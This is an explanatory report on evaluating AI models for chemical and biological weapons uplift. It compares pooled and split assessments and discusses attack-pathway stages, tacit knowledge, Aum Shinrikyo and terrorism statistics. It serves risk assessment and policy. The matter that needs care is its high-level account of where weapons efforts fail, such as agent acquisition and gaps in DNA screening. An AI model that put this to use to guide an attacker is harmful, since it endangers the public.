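# Assessing Biological and Chemical Misuse Risks Separately in AI Evaluation

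## What CBRN means and three ways of grouping the risks

Before releasing a new AI model, developers commonly test whether it could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Governments, armed forces and AI companies group these four under the abbreviation CBRN. Someone must then use the test results to decide whether to release the model, restrict it, or hold it back until better protections are ready, and whether one verdict can cover all four kinds of weapon. A model may be dangerous in one field and close to useless in another, and a single verdict hides the difference. This problem is greatest for chemical and biological weapons, since developers and officials often assess the two together.

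### The four domains

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), a team from Amazon working with outside weapons specialists, set out to measure how far a model helps non-experts plan an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* classes as chemical any toxic substance that harms through a physiological or biochemical reaction, from nerve agents to industrial chemicals that someone releases on purpose. Its biological domain covers living organisms that an attacker uses to cause disease, death or contamination, as well as toxins, the poisons that living organisms make. Radiological weapons harm through ionising radiation or contamination, as a "dirty bomb" does when it scatters radioactive material. Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, producing blast and heat as well as radiation.

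International law draws similar lines, but it defines weapons by purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention, published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons), defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a chemical intended for weapons purposes counts as a weapon even if it is on none of the convention's lists. The Biological Weapons Convention similarly bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). This is awkward for anyone designing an AI test, because a definition by purpose gives no closed list of forbidden topics and the same answer may help both a toxicologist and a poisoner.

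Toxins complicate the split between biological and chemical risks because they fall under both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which apply whatever a substance's origin. An overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, gives the scientific distinction that the World Health Organization drew in 1970: biological agents depend for their effect on multiplying inside the victim, while toxins are inanimate, cannot reproduce and are chemical by nature. Gupta and colleagues put toxins in the biological domain, but another evaluator could reasonably put them in the chemical one. Anyone who wants separate verdicts for the two domains therefore has to state which one includes toxins.

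International law covers radiological weapons much less. The United Nations (1985) described them as weapons that would disperse radioactive substances to injure people, and knew of none at the time. The UN General Assembly resolution *Radiological weapons* (2023) still urged states to start negotiating a ban on their use, and declared them "distinct and separate from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons". It passed by 164 votes to 4, with 13 abstentions.

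The *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1967) defines a nuclear weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has characteristics suited to war. Nuclear tests of AI do not always concern such a device. Gupta and colleagues asked participants in their nuclear exercise to plan how to acquire bomb material illicitly and smuggle it across a border, which the team regarded as the primary nuclear risk. The study's nuclear results are therefore about smuggling, whereas its chemical and biological exercises asked participants to plan production and release.

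### One label and its critics

These weapons were grouped together before the abbreviation "CBRN" existed. Enemark (2011), in *Farewell to WMD*, traces the official language of "mass destruction" back at least to November 1945, when US President Harry Truman and British Prime Minister Clement Attlee used it in a communiqué. A UN commission defined the phrase in 1948. The UNODA's *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) quotes the list: "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons", together with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. The list covers all four of today's domains and puts chemical and biological weapons in a single entry. Military planners later favoured "NBC", for nuclear, biological and chemical, and "CBRN" restored the radioactive weapons that "NBC" had left out.

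Arms-control scholars have objected to the collective term for decades. The physicist Panofsky (1998), in *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'*, argued that "lumping" the weapons together made each kind harder to control. His immediate worry was whether the United States should threaten nuclear retaliation against a chemical or biological attack. A label that treats all these weapons as equivalent makes such a threat look proportionate. Panofsky thought they were far from equivalent, and he compared them on several counts.

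He separated all three by destructive power. Nuclear weapons can multiply the explosive force of a military payload by up to a million. Weight for weight, biological agents might approach nuclear weapons in lethality, but only if an attacker dispersed them well and local conditions allowed them to survive, and he stressed that this potential was undemonstrated. He placed chemical weapons many orders of magnitude lower and concluded that counting them as weapons of mass destruction was misleading. His other criteria group chemical and biological weapons together, apart from nuclear ones. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright, while five states legally keep nuclear weapons. Protective equipment gives some protection against chemical and biological attack but hardly any against a nuclear explosion. Terrorists could plausibly use chemical or biological weapons, but he thought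 nuclear terrorism would be very difficult without a state sponsor.

Panofsky's points about law, defence and terrorism group chemical and biological weapons together, apart from nuclear weapons, but his point about lethality separates chemical weapons from biological ones. A reader applying his argument to AI has to choose which comparison matters for the decision at hand. He was also writing mostly about state arsenals, well before anyone was testing chatbots.

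Others dropped the term for broader reasons. Cirincione (2005) announced in *The End of “WMD”* that the Carnegie Endowment's reference book *Deadly Arsenals* would no longer use it, because it confused officials and justified policies that a more accurate assessment would not support. Enemark was especially wary of analogies between nuclear and biological weapons, which could lead governments to adopt inadequate or misdirected countermeasures. This objection applies more easily to AI than Panofsky's concern with retaliation does, because a developer who misjudges which field a model is dangerous in may put protections in the wrong place.

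War on the Rocks' *In Defense of 'WMD'* argues for keeping a collective label. It points to the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty, which restrict weapons of mass destruction without defining them, and counts the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons among the most successful arms-control efforts ever. This is a good argument for a common name in law and diplomacy, but a weaker one for a common measurement, because a developer can publish a report under the heading "CBRN" and still give a separate result for each of the four categories.

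### How an AI misuse assessment works

Evaluators begin with a threat pathway, the sequence of steps from choosing an agent to releasing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the biological pathway into ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification. Amplification means using a model to increase an attack's social impact. Gupta and colleagues use one sequence of steps for chemical and biological attacks and different ones for radiological and nuclear attacks.

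An attack succeeds only if every essential step does, so the value of a model's help depends on how many steps it improves and by how much. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50 percent chance at each, given success at the one before. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. A model that made one step certain would raise this to only about 6 percent, while a model that raised the chance at every step to 70 percent would raise it to about 17 percent. An evaluator who tests a single step can therefore miss most of the effect, or mistake a small effect for a large one.

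Evaluators want to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools, such as a search engine. A model that repeats a textbook explanation gives little uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Uplift also depends on the user's expertise. A clear explanation of the basics might help a novice but not an expert, who might instead gain from help with a new design that a novice could not use.

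"Novice" also needs a definition, which differs by field. For the chemical exercise, Gupta and colleagues required at least one completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject and excluded anyone with a degree in the field. For the biological exercise, the course had to cover microbiology, cell biology or a similar subject; anatomy and nutrition did not count. The team excluded complete beginners because it judged that they could not act on a model's guidance, and trained specialists because they could already do much of the work unaided.

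Evaluators have several ways to look for uplift. The cheapest is a knowledge test, or benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks that they can repeat with each new model. A high score shows that the model has relevant information, but not that a person could use it in a laboratory, where much depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. In red-teaming, experts interact with a model to try to draw out harmful help, which is useful for finding weaknesses that fixed tests do not cover. Controlled human studies come closest to measuring uplift itself, because they compare people who have the model with people who do not. These studies take place either at a computer or in a laboratory.

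The Amazon study shows how elaborate such a comparison must be. One group planned an attack using only internet search, a second had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if some measure showed a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of its scale (about one point on an eleven-point scale), both for people who wrote a plan with the model and for people who revised one with it. For the chemical, biological and radiological weapons scenarios, the team also set a harm floor of 100 casualties, the minimum damage that counted as severe. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are expert estimates of what would have happened.

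Developers compare results like these with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which their policy calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, using classifiers to detect and block dangerous exchanges, limiting access to vetted users, and protecting the model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained system. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators run many of the biological tests before these measures are in place, to see the full extent of the model's abilities. Separate tests then check whether the safeguards work. How a developer groups the weapons affects both stages, since the assessment of the model's abilities also determines which subjects the safeguards have to cover.

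### Pooled, paired and split assessment

A pooled assessment gives one threshold or verdict for all four domains. OpenAI (2023) took this approach in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, and gave "operational efficiencies" as one reason for grouping risks. A paired assessment gives one verdict for chemical and biological weapons together, often under the name "chem-bio", and either leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons or handles them separately. A split assessment gives chemical and biological weapons separate thresholds or verdicts.

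People who call for "separating" the risks may want to take chemical and biological weapons out of CBRN as a pair, or to divide them from each other. The best argument for taking them out as a pair is that a chatbot cannot give anyone fissile metal or a strong radioactive source. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI described the material requirements for biological and chemical threats as less onerous. The argument is weaker for radiological weapons, the only domain in which Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift. It also gives no reason to divide chemistry from biology and, if anything, implies that they are alike.

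The case for separating chemical and biological risks rests on other grounds. Attackers need different knowledge for each, a model may be better at one subject than the other, and some diseases can spread from person to person while a chemical cannot reproduce. OpenAI gave a version of this argument for tracking broad categories such as cybersecurity and CBRN separately, saying that ability does not necessarily rise at the same rate in every domain. The same reasoning applies within CBRN. The main objection is cost. Gupta and colleagues recruited 12 technical experts for chemistry and another 12 for biology, and invited more than 7,000 people to find just over 500 usable participants across the four domains. They could use the same 32 experts in terrorist operations across the domains, but they needed separate experts for chemistry and biology.

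A report can discuss biological and chemical risks together without assuming that one test covers both. In *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) treat the two fields together throughout. Yet their first recommendation is for explicit requirements to evaluate general-purpose AI systems for chemical weapons use, which suggests that they did not expect a joint heading to guarantee that chemical risks would be tested.

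Suppose that evaluators grade attack plans on an eleven-point scale, and that a gain of one point crosses the threshold. A hypothetical model improves chemical plans by 1.6 points, biological plans by 0.2, radiological plans by 0.3 and nuclear plans by 0.1. Only the chemical gain is large enough to cross the threshold, so what the developer reports depends on how it groups the risks and how it combines results within each group.

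| Scheme | One crossing is enough | Average of the domains | Biology stands in for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | CBRN: above threshold | CBRN: below (average 0.55) | CBRN: below (0.2) |
| Paired | Chem-bio: above threshold | Chem-bio: below (average 0.9) | Chem-bio: below (0.2) |
| Split | Chemical: above; biological: below | Does not arise | Does not arise |

Averaging is hard to defend, because an attacker needs only one weapon that works. The other two columns are the serious options. If one crossing is enough, the pooled and paired schemes both catch the danger, but an outsider cannot tell from either verdict that chemistry caused it. The developer may then restrict biological questions as tightly as chemical ones, limiting biologists because of a risk that the model does not pose in their field. If evaluators use the biology result as a proxy for the whole group, both schemes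 miss the danger, and the developer releases the model without the chemical safeguards it needs. A developer that tests all four domains and publishes each result avoids both errors, even if it keeps a single pooled threshold.

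## What chemical and biological weapons each demand of an attacker

Chemical and biological weapons demand different skills of an attacker, and an AI model can be good at supplying one set and poor at supplying the other. A single verdict covering both kinds of weapon can therefore mislead the people who have to act on it, which is the case for assessing the two risks separately.

Only tests of models can settle whether their abilities are uneven across the two fields. The claim that chemical and biological weapons demand different skills is older than AI, and anyone can check it against the history of weapons programmes. A difference between the two pathways supports assessing them separately only if it lies in what attackers have to know or be able to do, at a stage where advice could change the outcome. If the only difference were that governments guard one set of materials more closely,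 one test of a chatbot's knowledge might still be enough for both fields, because a chatbot cannot hand over either set.

### The pathway stage by stage

Gupta and colleagues gave participants in their chemical and biological exercises an agent and a target, and asked them to plan the same remaining stages: acquiring resources (people as well as materials), producing the agent (from laboratory work to scale-up), preparing it for a delivery device, deploying it, and protecting themselves while getting past defences. The shared list is weak evidence that the two weapons make similar demands, because most manufacturing looks alike when described this generally. The weapons differ in what each stage requires.

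A model could help by stating facts, planning the tasks and their order, troubleshooting, or designing something new, such as a molecule or a DNA sequence. The table lists these kinds of help alongside the demands of each stage.

| Stage | Chemical weapon | Biological weapon | AI help that would matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Materials range from common industrial chemicals to closely watched ingredients; attempts fail when a seller or site guard intervenes | A harmful strain, or synthetic DNA and the skill to use it; attempts fail when a supplier refuses or the strain proves harmless | Facts and planning; design, if the agent is new |
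| Production | Training in chemistry; failures include an impure product and accidents | Practice in keeping organisms alive and pure; failures include contamination and lost potency | Troubleshooting |
| Preparation for release | Keeping a substance stable | Keeping an organism alive and infectious | Troubleshooting |
| Delivery | Engineering; failure means that too little reaches people | Engineering, and an agent that survives release | Planning |
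| Self-protection | Exposure often injures quickly | Infection may show only days later | Facts |

Some chemicals that could be used as weapons are much harder to acquire than others. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), an expert committee's review of US strategy, places chemicals on a spectrum from household products, through industrial chemicals in plants and factories, to nerve agents and many of their key ingredients, which are extremely hard to obtain. An attacker who wants to make a nerve agent also faces technical barriers that the committee called extremely high. Federal agencies told the committee that terrorists mostly misuse industrial chemicals, and do so opportunistically. These attackers do not need to make the chemical, so they have little use for a model's knowledge of synthesis. A chemistry test that covers only synthesis would therefore miss the kind of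 attack that terrorists most often attempt.

An attacker using a biological weapon can seldom skip production, but needs less starting material than a chemical attacker because living organisms multiply. Getting the right organism is the hard part. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, a study of the Japanese cult that tried to make both kinds of weapon, Bleek judges that obtaining an agent is probably the greatest hurdle to successful bioterrorism.

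The skills differ most in production. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, points out that each stage of development exposes a biological agent to contamination and to changes in its surroundings, either of which can ruin the whole effort. Even the American and Soviet state programmes at times could not overcome contamination, and some of their agents failed partway through development. A toxic chemical is not alive, so no contaminant can outgrow it, and a chemist can compare it with published properties to check whether it is the intended substance. Chemical production can also fail, sometimes injuring the people doing the work, but diagnosing those failures takes different training. A model that could help a chemist troubleshoot a reaction might therefore be of no use to someone whose culture had died.

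The requirements for chemical and biological attacks become more similar at the later stages. Preparing an agent for release still depends on whether it is alive, and Panofsky's estimate of biological lethality assumed that the agent would survive dispersal. But spreading any agent is largely an engineering problem. Bleek considers it a serious secondary hurdle that popular discussion tends to overlook, since an attacker has to reach many people without becoming a casualty. Contagious diseases are a partial exception because infected people would do some of the spreading.

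Self-protection involves two tasks. Attackers have to avoid poisoning or infecting themselves, which requires field-specific knowledge of a kind that every legitimate laboratory teaches. They also have to avoid arrest, which has nothing to do with science. Gupta and colleagues' grading fits this division. One pool of experts graded the technical steps, and a separate pool estimated how likely security forces were to stop the plot and how likely the attacker was to carry out its non-scientific parts.

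In both fields, AI can help with design but does not remove the need for laboratory work, although for different reasons. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), scientists still have to test an AI-designed protein or molecule in a laboratory to find out whether it works. A useful small molecule must also be practical to make, cross the relevant physical barriers, and act on the intended targets in the cell. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, somebody must likewise synthesise and evaluate an AI-generated DNA sequence before anyone knows whether it has any practical value.

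Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that somebody has to coordinate the stages, a task that no list of stages includes. This means having the right people, supplies and organisation at each stage, and adjusting them as conditions change. She thinks assessors of new technology neglect this work because they look mainly at the design of an agent. She wants them to ask which stage a technology speeds up, whether the benefit carries over to later stages, what complications it introduces, and whether using it takes expertise of its own. She wrote these questions for biology. They would suit a chemical assessment equally well, but the answers would differ because the stages are different.

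On this comparison, chemical and biological weapons differ most in the skills needed to produce or obtain an agent, less in those needed to deliver it, and least in those needed for secrecy and project management. An evaluator could reasonably use one test of operational planning for both fields, but would need a separate test of laboratory troubleshooting for each.

### Controls on chemicals, pathogens and DNA

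Governments and suppliers try to stop both chemical and biological attackers at the acquisition stage, but they look for different things in each case. Chemical controls concentrate on named substances and the places that hold them. In the United States, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards encouraged better security at chemical sites until the programme's legal authority expired, and lawmakers had not renewed it when the National Academies' committee reported in 2024. The committee wanted industry to replace hazardous chemicals with safer ones where possible and the government to prepare for attacks by insiders, since a plant employee may be able to cause great harm without making anything.

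Chemicals are hard to control mainly because there are so many of them. According to the committee, chemists have synthesised or isolated more than 200 million and identify another every three or four seconds. Many dangerous chemicals also have large legitimate markets, so banning them would be impractical, and one can infer little about a buyer's intentions from an ordinary purchase. The committee concluded that nobody could identify and prevent every chemical threat.

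AI could lengthen the list of substances to watch. Chaudhry and Klein describe an exercise in which a toxicology company used its drug-discovery software to look for poisons instead of medicines. The software generated thousands of apparently toxic new compounds, and most of them, along with their key ingredients, were not on any government watch-list. This is a weakness in any control that relies on names. But the compounds were only predictions, and an unknown share of them would fail the National Academies' conditions for a useful small molecule.

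Controls on biology focus on access to a harmful organism or to the DNA that encodes one. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with sequences from known pathogens and check who the customer is. A supplier can judge the risk of a DNA order much better than the risk of an industrial chemical order, because the sequence indicates what the product might do. Chaudhry and Klein urged the US government to require checks on both customers and orders, using a standard screening method. Comparison with known sequences is less reliable when a sequence is new. The Congressional Research Service reports a concern at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency, that current screening tools might miss dangerous sequences designed by AI.

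Suppliers of existing pathogens are another control point. Fear of leaving a trail can deter buyers even when a supplier would not refuse them. Bleek presumes that Aum Shinrikyo avoided legitimate culture collections, which supply microbes to researchers, because an order could have led investigators back to the cult.

There is disagreement about how well these barriers are holding. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), by the AI developer Anthropic, argues that cheaper DNA synthesis and standardised laboratory supplies have weakened material barriers that once gave unplanned protection against biological attack. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has more confidence in controls, which she thinks can slow a covert programme even when they do not keep everything out of its reach. Export controls force the programme to buy from scattered sources, so its materials and technology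 do not work well together. It then has to do extra research, which takes time and exposes gaps in its knowledge. She also wants the Biological Weapons Convention to add on-site inspections, because even the threat of one has led programmes to suspend work or move equipment. She expects such interruptions to hurt biological weapons programmes most, since biological agents tolerate changes in their environment poorly.

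In a 2024 report, the US Department of Homeland Security linked the danger from AI to limitations in the country's biological and chemical security regulation, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports that access to a laboratory was still a hurdle, although the department worried about cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers.

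These controls on materials determine how much risk a good answer from a model adds. Advice about making a substance adds little risk if the attacker cannot get the ingredients, or can get a comparably harmful substance ready-made. Chemical advice is most dangerous between these extremes, when the attacker can get the materials but lacks the skill. Biology has a similar middle range, but its limits depend on the practices of DNA suppliers and pathogen collections, and shift when those practices change. To estimate risk from test scores, a developer therefore needs to assess access to materials separately for each field, even if the scores are equal.

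### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The most contested difference between the two fields is how much each depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions cannot convey. If this skill is the main barrier in biology, a chatbot that writes excellent instructions may change little. The same chatbot could be more dangerous in chemistry if practical skill matters less there.

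People who expect technology to remove the barrier predict "de-skilling", in which new tools let less skilled people do what used to take experts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is the most persistent critic of this idea. Since the 1980s, people have made the same prediction about a series of technologies, including synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and gene editing, and they now make it about AI.

Her best evidence comes from the Soviet Union. Scientists at a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team of the original designers came to work with them, and they then needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to the site. The finished weapon differed from the Russian design. The staff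 were trained and had state backing and the correct documents, so something other than a lack of written information delayed them.

She locates such knowledge in individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals have personal skills, some unconscious, which a colleague can pick up only by working beside them for a long time. Teams develop communal knowledge that no single member has and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations have working habits that can either spread know-how or block it. If she is right, a model that talks to one person addresses only part of an attacker's problem.

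On AI advice in particular, she argues that novices cannot tell when a model's instructions contain a serious error, and recent experiments have found such errors. Even perfect instructions would not give them the practical skill or the judgement to adjust a protocol to local conditions. Experts could make better use of the advice, but they would still have to test it in a laboratory.

Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, object that commentators often take the "de-skilling" of biology to mean that any layperson can now do biology outside a professional institution. A technique can become easier for trained biologists without becoming easy for anyone else. This matters for AI tests because a model could greatly help graduate students but barely help the novices whom many studies recruit.

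The opposing view, that tacit knowledge is becoming easier to acquire, also predates chatbots. The New Atlantis' *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* describes both views and mentions a scientific journal that has published videos of laboratory techniques since 2006 to show details that text leaves out. If a video can convey part of what was once tacit, perhaps a model that answers questions about the user's own experiment can too. Harvard's Belfer Center expects language models to substitute for knowledge that previously took decades of experience to acquire.

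The two sides partly disagree about what counts as tacit knowledge. Anthropic includes both unwritten elements of a protocol and skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising from subtle visual cues that a reaction has reached the right point. A model trained on a wide range of texts might supply the unwritten elements. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that people can put some tacit knowledge into words, but objects that analysts treat this part as if it were all tacit knowledge. Both sides may be right about the examples they use.

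Laboratory evidence would do more to settle the matter than definitions, and Anthropic has a little. In 2024 it ran a pilot in which some participants carried out basic biology procedures with help from its model Claude, and others with only the internet. The model gave no detectable uplift. The company was surprised that everyone did well, even without the model, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had claimed. But the pilot had only eight participants and tested simple procedures. Completing a basic protocol in an equipped laboratory is much easier than combining all the stages of making a weapon.

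Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the tacit-knowledge view more directly in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments that count on this barrier create a false sense of security. Three models from 2024 gave them accurate guidance on a demanding virology task, which they regard as evidence that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Nobody followed the guidance in a laboratory as part of these dialogues, so they show that a model can describe the steps, but not whether a description is enough to carry them out, which is the point in dispute.

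Brent and McKelvey challenge the importance of tacit knowledge in biological weapons partly by citing Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. If tacit knowledge is less of a barrier in chemistry than in biology, his success reveals little about biological weapons. Breivik also advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but Bleek knows of no evidence that he obtained the anthrax bacterium or the means to produce and spread it. Without knowing whether he tried, nobody can count this as a failed attempt in biology to compare with his success in chemistry.

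Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the major study of Aum Shinrikyo, thinks tacit knowledge is less of a constraint in chemistry than in biology. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news account from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quotes him on biology: "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." With chemical weapons, he said, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe".

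Danzig compared trained chemists with biologists who lacked the right experience, and he did not suggest that an untrained person could follow the recipe. Chemists, too, learn by experience to recognise when a reaction is going wrong. The National Academies' committee called the barriers to nerve agents extremely high, which it would not have done if instructions were enough. The two fields probably differ because ordinary training in chemistry carries over to an unfamiliar substance better than training in one branch of biology carries over to an unfamiliar organism. This generalisation rests on limited evidence, much of it from a single organisation.

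### One organisation, two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo is the best available comparison because it attempted both chemical and biological weapons with the same leaders, money and motives. It began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and became an apocalyptic cult under its founder, Shoko Asahara. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study that Danzig led for a think tank, drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. The second edition (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) added further analysis of both programmes. Bleek worked on the early stages of the research and later wrote about its biological side.

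By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. But a tight inner circle did much of the sensitive work, and about a dozen of its members personally committed crimes that included releasing biological and chemical agents. Rank-and-file members helped staff the production sites, often without knowing what the sites were for.

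Seiichi Endo, who headed the biological programme, had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then begun doctoral work on viruses. Another senior member was a physician. This was respectable scientific talent, but not quite the right kind, because the two agents the cult seriously pursued, anthrax and botulinum toxin, both come from bacteria. Treaties class a toxin as both a chemical and a biological weapon, but making this one still depended on growing bacteria, which required a biologist's skills.

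Between 1990 and 1993 the cult released material from both efforts several times, apparently harming no one. Some members accidentally exposed themselves to what they had made and suffered no ill effects. Bleek thinks this was most likely because the cult never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. He also thinks it would probably have failed even with dangerous strains, because it faced other obstacles at almost every stage. Asahara came to believe that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

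The chemical programme ran alongside the biological one and eventually replaced it. The cult produced the nerve agent sarin and released it in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to CNAS, these attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill. The cult also made small quantities of several other chemical agents and tried to assassinate individuals with some of them, to little effect.

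Many of the cult's problems affected both programmes. Its leaders exaggerated the progress of their favourite projects to please Asahara. Danzig judges that Japanese police pursued the group laxly, but when they arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the others expected a raid and dismantled both the chemical and biological facilities. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert groups in general manage people in ways that hinder learning, because they are trying to avoid detection. These shared problems can't explain why only the chemical programme killed people. The practical demands of working with living organisms, which only the biological programme faced, are an obvious candidate.

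The different demands of chemical and biological weapons are not the only possible explanation for Aum Shinrikyo's greater success with sarin. The cult had a virologist running its work on bacteria, so its biological programme may have failed because of poor recruitment rather than the difficulty of biology. The sarin attacks also followed years of failed attempts at mass attack, and the group may have learned from them. Bleek attributes much of the biological failure to bungling that a more competent group might avoid. The events are also three decades old, and the cult had neither cheap synthetic DNA nor an AI model to consult. One case is not enough to separate these explanations or to establish how much a chatbot would have helped either programme.

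The case shows how judging one field by the other can mislead. At the end of 1993, an analyst who knew every detail of the biological programme and nothing about the chemical one would have seen several years of effort, a great deal of money spent, repeated releases and no known victims. If the analyst had treated that record as a proxy for the cult's ability with weapons in general, they would have rated the danger as low, but the cult attacked Matsumoto in 1994.

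## How much harm each can do, and how often each is tried

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing biology first, because biological threats have the "higher potential severity". A developer who had time to test only one field and went by Aum Shinrikyo's record would choose chemistry. The record shows how often attackers have succeeded with each weapon, whereas OpenAI is worried about how bad the worst attack could be. A developer has to weigh frequency against severity and decide how small a harm it is willing to ignore.

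### The arithmetic of contagion

The amount released, the place and the number of people nearby limit how many people a chemical attack can harm. To harm twice as many, an attacker has to release about twice as much or find a denser crowd. A contagious disease isn't limited in this way, because the first people infected can pass it to others who were nowhere near the release.

Epidemiologists measure this spread with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. If an outbreak begins with one case, the total number of cases after n generations of spread is

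1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ = (Rⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (R − 1), for any R other than 1.

Starting from one case, when R is 2, the first generation has 2 new cases, the second has 4, and the tenth has 1,024, for a total of 2,047 including the first case. When R is 0.5, each generation is half the size of the one before, and the total stays below 2.

| New infections per case (R) | Total cases after ten generations |
|---|---|
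| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 171 |
| 2 | 2,047 |
| 3 | 88,573 |

Most infections do not kill. If 1 percent of these patients died, 2,047 cases would mean about 20 deaths, roughly as many as Aum Shinrikyo killed with sarin. Five more generations of doubling would bring the total to 65,535 cases and about 655 deaths, without the attacker doing anything more. The size of the release also matters much less than it does for a chemical. An outbreak that starts with one case and doubles each generation has more than 100 new cases by the seventh, so an attacker who infects 100 people at the start is less than seven generations ahead of one who infects a single person.

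Real outbreaks eventually stop doubling because people become immune or avoid one another, and governments respond. If these changes cut R from 2 to 0.5 after the fifth generation, the outbreak would end at about 95 cases. The severity argument therefore depends on how likely the authorities are to react in time. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) argue that evaluators should concentrate on pandemic-scale harms, because there may be little opportunity to stop a pandemic once it starts. They include epidemics in animals and plants, and accidents as well as attacks. They also think that asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" is too ambiguous, because the answer does not show whether the harm would be large.

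Their distinction also divides biological agents. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, and toxins cannot reproduce, so the toll from either, as with chemicals, depends on how many people the release reaches. Gupta and colleagues give the deliberate release of smallpox and contamination with ricin, a plant toxin, as examples of biological attacks, but the arithmetic above applies to smallpox and not to ricin. It therefore supports putting contagious agents first, and testing a model's knowledge of ricin does not measure pandemic risk.

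### What attackers have tried

The fullest public record comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder) introduced a START database of 517 terrorism-related CBRN events between 1990 and 2017. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes START's current database of 593 events up to 2024. It covers groups and individuals acting independently of any state, mostly for ideological reasons, and includes plots that they abandoned or that the authorities stopped. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) breaks down casualties by weapon type, using an earlier version of the same database that ended at 2020.

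| Measure | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 593 events, 1990–2024 (Binder) | 76.9% | 22.3% |
| Share of 284 attacks and attempted attacks, 1990–2024 (Binder) | 83.5% | 9.9% |
| Events, 1990–2020 (Tin and colleagues) | 434 | 123 |
| Deaths, 1990–2020 (Tin and colleagues) | 965 | 19 |
| Injuries, 1990–2020 (Tin and colleagues) | 7,540 | 59 |

Chemical weapons rank above biological weapons on every measure. Tin and colleagues calculate 2.22 deaths per chemical event, about 15 times the 0.15 per biological event. These averages include plots that never became attacks, so the average for actual attacks is higher. Aum Shinrikyo's two sarin attacks killed one more person than all the biological events Tin and colleagues counted.

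Binder reports 546 deaths, while Tin and colleagues found 980 over a shorter period. Binder counts only people killed by the chemical, biological or radioactive material itself. Tin and colleagues count total fatalities, which probably include people killed by explosives or gunfire in the same attacks. Binder's figure is the better measure of deaths caused by the weapons themselves, but it is too low because in 28 attacks nobody could establish how many people the material had killed. Both counts rely on public sources, which cover some countries much better than others.

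Binder's percentages also suggest that biological plots fail earlier. They imply that roughly half of the chemical events (about 237 of 456) reached the stage of an attack or attempt, compared with roughly a fifth of the biological events (about 28 of 132). Plotters may give up on biology because it is harder, as the history of Aum Shinrikyo suggests, or police may catch them sooner. If difficulty is the reason, a model that reduced the difficulty could bring the biological rate closer to the chemical one, and past frequency would be a poor guide to the future.

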